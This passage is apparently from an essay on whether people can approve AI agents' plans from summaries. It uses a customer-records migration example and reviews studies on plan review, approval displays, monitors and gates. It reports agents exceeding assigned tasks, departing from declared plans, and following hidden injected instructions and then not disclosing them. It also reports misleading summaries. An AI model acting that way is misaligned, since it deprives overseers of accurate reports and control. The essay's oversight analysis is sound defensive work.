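| Smith and colleagues, leaflet trial | Understanding and intention | The researchers' key, based partly on official guidelines |
| *iKNOW* | Understanding of risk | A calculated risk |
| Reyna and Mills, course for adolescents | Mainly reported behaviour and intentions | No answer was right, since the aim was less risk taking |
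| Nolte and colleagues | Amount of information people looked at | No answer was right |
| *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* | Judgments and self-rated understanding | The same numbers that the tutorial taught people to read |
| Quan and Chin | Choices, searching and confidence | Weights showing how important each fact was |
| Baer and colleagues | Predictions, descriptions of the rule and self-rated understanding | A rule the researchers had built in |

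The problem is clearest in the experiment with Information Tracer. People learned from the tutorial that high numbers may indicate a campaign, and the researchers classed a page as coordinated if its numbers were high, so anyone who followed the tutorial was correct by definition. The measures are not arbitrary, since the tool's makers chose them because of patterns in earlier campaigns. But the experiment would have come out the same way even if the measures had been worthless, because the researchers had no independent evidence of who had spread the three pages.

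Quan and Chin's study has a milder version of this problem. They counted an option as better if its facts had a higher total importance, but a participant with unusual priorities could understand everything and still choose the other option.

The screening leaflet shows how a text and its test can shape each other. Before the trial, Smith and colleagues tried the leaflet on 28 people in three rounds, using eight true-or-false statements worded in its style. Readers could consult the leaflet as they answered. If fewer than 80% of the readers in a round got a statement right, the team rewrote the text. In the first round, too many people thought that an abnormal result always means cancer, so the team added a sentence saying that it doesn't. After the second round also fell short, the team added that most follow-up tests find no cancer, and the leaflet passed in the third round.

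Each round had only eight to ten people, so one person's answer could decide whether a statement passed. The average score was 7.2 out of eight in the first round, then 7.1 and 7.2 in the later rounds. But the later rounds included more people with little education or poor literacy, so the text may have improved even though the scores did not.

This process doesn't seem to have inflated the results of the trial by much, even though the trial reused some of the statements. On the two statements that had prompted the rewriting, people with the leaflet did better than people with only the booklet by just 1.5 and 1.8 percentage points. The booklet also contained the answers to all nine statements in the trial, so people without the leaflet could have learned them too.

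The omissions are a bigger worry. In the team's study of the original booklet, the passage on follow-up testing had upset readers and put them off, so the new leaflet kept that subject to a minimum. None of the nine statements in the trial tested whether people knew what the follow-up involves. It is usually a colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel. A person could score nine out of nine without knowing that agreeing to a simple test at home might lead to one. The team had reason to fear that the passage would make people stop reading, but some readers might have refused the test because of what it told them.

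Baer and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing an AI whose rule they knew. Medical researchers can similarly establish the facts, as the *iKNOW* team did with its calculated risks, but they cannot establish in the same way which facts a patient needs. One remedy would be to let someone else write the questions, preferably someone who turned the operation down or regretted it. Ms Reid, for example, would have been well suited to write a test for Dr Feng's leaflet.

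Researchers could also turn the same-choice test into an experiment. They could ask people to choose on the gist alone, take them carefully through the details, and then ask them to choose again. If almost nobody switched, the gist was probably enough for that decision. Comparing two separate groups would be less informative, since averages can hide individual changes of mind. However, when the same people are asked twice, some will stand by their first answer to seem consistent. Researchers could reduce this by telling them that the first choice is provisional, or by having someone else ask the second time.

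## Approving an AI agent's plan on its gist

We can also apply the same-choice test on paper, if we know the plan and have some idea of what the approver wants. Suppose the office manager's firm now wants to move its customer records too, and the agent again proposes 40 steps. The first 30 copy the records into the new system, check that none are missing and switch the staff over. Step 31 deletes the old system's backups. The last nine close old logins and write up the job. The manager wants the move to go ahead, but she would keep the backups until her staff had used the new system for a few months. If she knew about step 31, she would tell the agent to take it out.

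### Three accurate summaries

All three summaries in the table are true.

| Summary | What it leaves open | Her choice | Does it suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Moves the customer records to the new system." | Whether the backups survive | Approve if they do, change the plan if they don't | No |
| "Copies the customer records to the new system, checks them, switches staff over and cleans up old files." | Whether "old files" includes the backups | Approve if it doesn't, change the plan if it does | No |
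| "Copies the customer records to the new system, checks them, switches staff over and permanently deletes the old backups." | Nothing about the backups | Change the plan | Yes, as far as the backups go |

The second summary is more than twice as long as the first but no more useful to her. It may be worse, because "checks them" is reassuring and "cleans up old files" sounds like housekeeping. The third is only one word longer than the second.

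If she says yes to the second summary, the agent will delete the backups, but it is doubtful whether she has permitted the deletion, since people approve an act as it was described to them.

Whether a summary is enough depends on the manager as well as the plan. If she kept her own copy of the backups in another building, she would approve the plan with or without step 31, so any of the three summaries would be enough.

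### What the summary has to keep

The third summary settles only the question of the backups. We can find out what else she needs to know by imagining pairs of plans that both fit this summary, where she would approve only one.

One plan moves the records as they are, while another merges any that look like duplicates because the agent took the aim to be a tidier list. So the summary has to state the purpose as the agent understands it. It also has to mention every irreversible step, such as overwriting the sales team's old notes while converting them to a new format.

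The manager would also want to know who else the plan affects, what access it needs, and what it spends. One version does everything inside the firm, while another sends customers' names and addresses to an outside company that checks them for errors. The agent might need an administrator's password for an hour or permanently, and it might spend nothing or sign up for a year's subscription. All of these plans "move the customer records", but she would treat them very differently.

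The person approving the plan also needs to understand the chance and cost of failure, and the alternatives. Suppose keeping the backups for three more months would cost £50, and rebuilding lost records by hand would cost £50,000. Let *p* be the chance that someone discovers a fault within those three months that only the backups could repair. Deleting them at once is better only if £50,000 × *p* is less than £50, so *p* must be below 1 in 1,000. She doesn't know *p*, but she can be fairly sure it is higher than that for a job nobody has done before. She can make this comparison only if she knows she could keep the backups. Otherwise she may think she has to accept or refuse the whole plan.

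A summary that met all these requirements might read:

> This plan moves all customer records, unchanged, to the new system so the sales team can use it from Monday. Step 31 permanently deletes the old backups. Step 12 sends customers' names and addresses to an outside company, which charges £180 to check them. The agent needs administrator access to both systems until Sunday night. There has been no trial run, so the chance of a faulty copy is unknown. If the copy is faulty and the backups are gone, rebuilding the records will cost about £50,000. Keeping the backups for three months would cost £50.

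She could read this in under a minute. It omits nearly all of the 40 steps, including the order in which the agent copies the files, because none of that would change her mind. It includes exact facts, such as the step numbers and the prices, but she doesn't have to remember them as long as she understands that one step is irreversible and that avoiding it is cheap.

Programmers seem to look for many of the same things. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* were most reluctant to let agents have sensitive data or privileged access, take destructive actions, or go outside the task.

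A list like this cannot cover everything. If the agent plans to switch the staff over on the last Friday of the month, when the firm sends its invoices, the manager will want to change the date. The agent might not mention the date unless it knew about the invoices.

### How well people review agents' plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) asked 248 people to work with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or paying off a credit card. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan for each task, and three of the six plans were flawed. Only some participants could edit the plans, but the researchers asked everyone whether they trusted each plan to give the right result.

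One task involved two currency exchanges. The plan put both into a single step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it was bound to miss one. Among people who could not edit this plan, 80–89% trusted it, and the agent never completed the task correctly. Across all the tasks and groups, people's trust matched the quality of the plan in 75–97% of cases when the plan was sound but in only 3–27% when it was flawed, so they seem to have trusted nearly every plan. The plans were convincing, He and colleagues suggest, because they were clear, logical and covered most of what the task required.

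People were probably less gullible than the figures for flawed plans suggest. The credit card plan was flawed, but the agent got the right result 78% of the time when it carried out the plan with no human involvement, so trusting it was reasonable. A person can also judge a plan correctly and still be wrong about what the agent will do. The plan for a trip to Japan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. It succeeded in only 3–6% of cases when nobody checked its actions, and in 22–23% when people reviewed each one.

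Editing raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to 10–13%. But people also edited the three sound plans and made them worse on average. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is years out of date. A current model would make fewer mistakes, but its plans would also look more convincing, and it is hard to say which effect would matter more.

People also struggle when they can see what an agent has done. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though participants could read the plan, every action and summaries of groups of actions. One participant, who had asked for a pizza, believed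 the agent's log when it listed three items added to the order, but only two were in the basket.

The researchers then tried other displays. People found the fewest errors when they saw a flowchart of the agent's process. When they wrongly accepted an answer, they often said the process had seemed reasonable. This resembles Reyna's example of a gist that is coherent but false. "It looked up the prices and compared them" is a coherent account of what the agent did, and it would still be true if the agent had looked up the wrong prices.

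A final design set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right. These results are tentative because the study had only 12 participants, though Quan and Chin's gist summaries had a similar effect on confidence.

The best evidence on what an approver should see comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In its main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into report.csv and later asks permission to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks harmless unless the approver knows how the agent made the file.

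Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions about requests of this kind, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four displays.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
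| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, which weakens the case that a short description is enough. The consequence statement was a better gist because, in the invoice example, it stated that the file came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. It seems to have reduced unsafe approvals further. After adjustment, the rate was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the plain log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The study also cannot show how people would do with the consequence statement alone, because everyone who saw it could also inspect the events behind it.

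Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 whether they saw the log or the consequence statement. An approver in an office would see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, and might be less alert.

Asking at the right moment doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised an agent through a simulated day that included seven actions beyond its assigned tasks. Some approved every action themselves, some had a model choose which actions to refer to them, and some wrote standing rules in advance. The model referred all seven overreaching actions, but *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. It also reports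 that the standing rules blocked less overreach than either alternative.

Exact details are also inadequate if the approver can't tell what they mean. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that uninformative approval requests played a part in 31 of them. The requests showed commands without explaining what they would do to the files. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py", for instance, authorises whatever is in that script. She has read the command word for word but doesn't know the gist of what it will do. Fatigue from answering too many requests is a separate cause of poor review, and better summaries won't fix it if there are still hundreds to read.

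*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most writing on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks, and all of the research described here shares that weakness. A volunteer who approves a fake transfer loses nothing, unlike the office manager, who might lose her job.

### Where surgery is a poor guide

The carotid surgeons could take their 2% from earlier operations, and Dr Feng could have given Ms Reid the 4% figure, but nobody has moved this firm's customer records before, so the manager has no such figure. Sometimes she doesn't need one. If keeping the backups costs £50, she only needs to know that the chance of a serious fault is above 1 in 1,000. But if keeping them costs £2,500, deleting them is the better choice when the chance is below 5%, and she can't decide knowing only that there is "some chance" of a fault.

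The agent could produce evidence by rehearsing the move on a copy of the records. If the rehearsals are independent and the true failure rate is 5%, the chance of 59 clean rehearsals in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. That many clean rehearsals would therefore be good evidence that the rate is lower than 5%, and an agent might be able to do them overnight. But rehearsals won't reveal faults that appear only when people use the system, such as a missing field that the accounts department needs once a year.

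An agent usually summarizes a plan it wrote itself, much as a surgeon usually explains an operation they recommended. But the surgeon has professional duties and may have to defend the explanation in court. An agent's summary can also be wrong because someone else has interfered. In the invoice example, the agent copies the raw rows because a supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and an agent that has followed such instructions can't be relied on to mention them.

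AI-written summaries can also mislead when nobody has interfered with them. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compares 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts they came from. Most of the models made the findings sound broader than they were, even when instructed to be accurate, and three of them did so in 26–73% of cases. The summaries left out details that limited a finding's scope. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

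Those models are now old, and summarizing a scientific paper is different from summarizing a plan, so we can't infer from the figures how often a current agent would make this mistake. For example, an agent might shorten "copies the records of customers who have ordered since 2020" to "copies the customer records". The shorter version is a natural gist, so the manager would have no reason to suspect it. The records of customers who haven't ordered since 2020 would then be lost along with the backups.

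An agent may depart from its plan for no good reason, unlike a surgeon who has to change course after finding something unexpected. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three language models write plans and then pass them to a general-purpose agent that was not forced to follow them. Depending on the model and the type of task, the agent carried out the planned steps in order in 12–68% of runs. For plans of more than ten steps, the range was 0–33%, although some of those figures come from very few runs. The models were fairly small or designed for speed, so the strongest agents may do better.

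A change of order is often harmless, and an agent that adapts to what it finds may do a better job. But the measure also ignores extra actions between the planned steps, which an approver would care about. An agent that did all 40 steps in order and also deleted the sales team's calendar would count as faithful. Even fully informed approval does not ensure that an agent keeps to the plan. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which tended in tests to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

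Ms Reid knew what it would mean to lose her voice, even though she misjudged the risk. The manager may not know what kinds of harm are possible. If she has never had to restore a lost database, she may not realise that the backups are separate from the records, so she won't think to ask about them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users of agents have to foresee the consequences of each step while trying to get their own work done. A patient who asks "What could go wrong?" will usually get an answer from someone who has seen it go wrong. The manager can ask the agent the same question, but she will find it harder to tell whether the answer is complete.

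The manager is also accepting risks for other people. A patient consents to an operation on her own body, but this plan sends an outside company the addresses of customers who have not consented. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) asks whose consent should govern effects on bystanders like these. However well the manager understands the plan, her approval can settle only what the firm permits the agent to do, not what the customers would permit.

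### Whether a manager should settle for the gist

Reviewing every step of a long plan is often unrealistic. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues concluded that a list detailed enough to reveal errors is too long for people to use. One participant in *Plan-Then-Execute* complained that the plans were "far, far too detailed" and doubted that anyone needed to see them in full. If the firm required the manager to read all 40 steps, she would probably skim them and approve the plan, and the firm would wrongly record that she had reviewed it carefully.

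Defenders of gist can add that experts don't use every detail either, as Lloyd and Reyna found with physicians. An experienced database administrator would probably go straight to the backups, permissions and test results, and might approve the plan in two minutes.

But the administrator, unlike the manager, knows which steps she can ignore. The finding about experts therefore supports letting an administrator approve plans on their gist, or having one decide what the manager's summary must contain. It gives little support for letting the manager rely on whatever summary the agent writes.

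Checking a plan also differs from diagnosing a patient. A physician can send a man with crushing chest pain to hospital without settling every other detail of his history, but one bad step in a plan can spoil 39 good ones. "Moves the records safely" may describe the plan well overall and still be disastrously wrong about step 31. Gist is a good guide to what most of a plan does, but an approver also has to consider the exceptions.

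This objection is weaker when every step can be undone. If the manager approves the copying on a rough summary and something goes wrong, the firm still has the old system and its backups, so it loses an afternoon. Reading all 40 steps might take nearly as long. A coarse gist is usually enough for plans like that, provided she can rely on the claim that everything is reversible.

### Exact facts about a few steps

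Since exceptions are the problem, the agent could give the gist of the whole plan and the exact details of the few steps that are irreversible, expensive or visible to outsiders. The manager would see the wording of step 31 and the names of the files it deletes. She might recognise one as the archive that the firm's lawyer told her to keep, which neither the agent nor a general summary would have revealed. This seems the most useful of the available remedies, and it takes little extra effort.

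The agent could also remove step 31 from the plan and ask about it separately in three months, when the manager would know whether the new system worked. A surgical patient can rarely try out the result this way before deciding whether to make it permanent.

Exact disclosure works only if someone has chosen the right steps. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an AI's explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them check the answer. Their example is a maze. If an AI claims there is a way through and draws the path, anyone can trace it to check the claim. If it claims there is no way through, showing one failed path doesn't prove the claim, because another path might work.

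The manager can easily verify the claim that step 31 of a 40-step plan deletes the backups, because she can open step 31. The claim that no other step is irreversible is much harder to verify, because she would have to open and understand the other 39. An approver usually depends more on the second kind of claim.

### Summaries from someone other than the agent

If the agent cannot be trusted to describe its own plan, another system could describe it. The ledger that Hossain and colleagues designed records what the agent does and traces where each file came from, without relying on the agent's account. In a separate test without human participants, its monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Violations the monitor misses do not appear in the approver's summary. The researchers warn that a confident but mistaken summary could make people more trusting, and they have not yet tested whether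 approvers would notice the mistake.

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) set a harder test using 100 real sessions between people and coding agents. They cut each session off before a piece of feedback from the user, then asked eight models to identify the decision that the user should have checked. In one example, the agent was about to clear up a session in a way that risked deleting saved data, much as in step 31. The best model scored 0.52 out of 1 on identifying the decision. Organising the evidence into a graph of the agent's behaviour helped most of the models.

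A score of about half is better than it sounds, since the monitor had to guess what a particular person would object to. But it is too low for the manager to assume that a plan is safe whenever the monitor raises no objection. A second summary is most useful when it disagrees with the first. If the agent writes "cleans up old files" and the monitor writes "deletes the only backups", she will want to open the plan. If similar models write both summaries, they may make the same mistake, and their agreement would reassure her more than it should.

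### Asking the approver to predict the consequences

Appelbaum's test, which asks people to explain something in their own words, would work for a plan too, but asking what would happen next may reveal more. Before the manager approves, a question might appear on her screen: "If the new system fails on Tuesday, where will you get the customer records?" If she answers "from the backups", she has misunderstood the plan, and the agent can show her step 31. She could answer correctly without knowing any technical terms.

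The approver should answer the question before she sees the agent's forecast. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before they have formed their own view. If the screen already shows the agent's forecast that the firm can recover the records, she will probably repeat it.

Someone has to write the question and know the answer. An agent that has overlooked the importance of the backups won't think to ask about them. Researchers who design both a leaflet and its test face the same problem. A firm could instead write a few standing questions for every plan, such as "What can't you undo?" and "Who outside the firm will notice?" Busy managers would soon resent answering them for trivial jobs, so it would make sense to ask only when a plan contains an irreversible step or affects outsiders.

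Baer and colleagues' experiment suggested that people can make correct predictions without understanding. A manager who can say where the records will be on Tuesday might still not know that the outside company is keeping a copy.

### Fresh approval when the gist changes

An agent that asked for approval again at every small departure from its plan would be unusable. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* suggests asking only when the agent leaves its expected path, but treats the threshold as an open question. One answer is that the agent should ask again if a change would make any part of the approved summary false, or would add something that a sufficient summary should have included.

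Suppose the new system rejects 300 customer records because they have no postcode. The agent could retry them in a different order, and the manager would not need to know. It could put them in a separate file for someone to fix, which is a small change and easy to undo. Or it could leave them out and go on to step 31. The plan would still more or less "move the customer records", but 300 of them would be lost for good, so she has not approved leaving them out.

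But the agent has to notice that the gist has changed, and it will carry on if it treats the 300 records as a minor error. A separate program that blocks certain actions until somebody approves them would be safer. Hossain and colleagues tested a program of this kind with two small models. It reduced the number of runs in which one agent carried out unauthorised actions from 52 to six, out of 120 that contained an attack. The number of harmless tasks that the agent finished also fell slightly, from 104 to 100 out of 120.

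In the firm's case, a simple gate could block the deletion of any backup until the manager had approved that deletion by name. This would work even if she misread the summary or the agent departed from its plan, but only if somebody had known in advance that backups are worth protecting.

### What Article 14 asks overseers to understand

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the AI Act's provision on human oversight, which lists what the overseer of a high-risk AI system must be able to do. The provision covers only high-risk systems, so it probably would not apply to an agent that moves an office's customer records, but it is still a useful comparison for what the person in charge needs to know.

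The person overseeing the system must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and watch for signs that something is wrong. She must be aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output. She must also be able to interpret the output correctly, reject or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

Most of this concerns the system rather than a particular plan. The manager could know that her agent is good at copying data and poor at judging what to delete without knowing that today's plan deletes the backups. Interpreting the output correctly comes closer to concerning the plan itself, if we count the plan as output. Someone who reads "cleans up old files" as removing temporary files has interpreted it wrongly. But the article doesn't specify how much detail a correct interpretation needs or require the overseer to know every step, so approving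 a plan on a good gist would be compatible with it.

It also places the duty on the design of the system, which must be provided to the firm in a form that enables its overseers to understand these things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Whether the manager actually understood them is a separate matter, so compliance is hard to judge from her approvals alone. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses how compliance could be tested.

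The law goes further for certain remote biometric identification systems, where at least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The firm could borrow this rule for irreversible steps and have the manager and a database administrator each check step 31 before it runs. The article's other safeguard, a stop button or something similar, would help her only before step 31 runs, because by step 32 the backups would already be gone.
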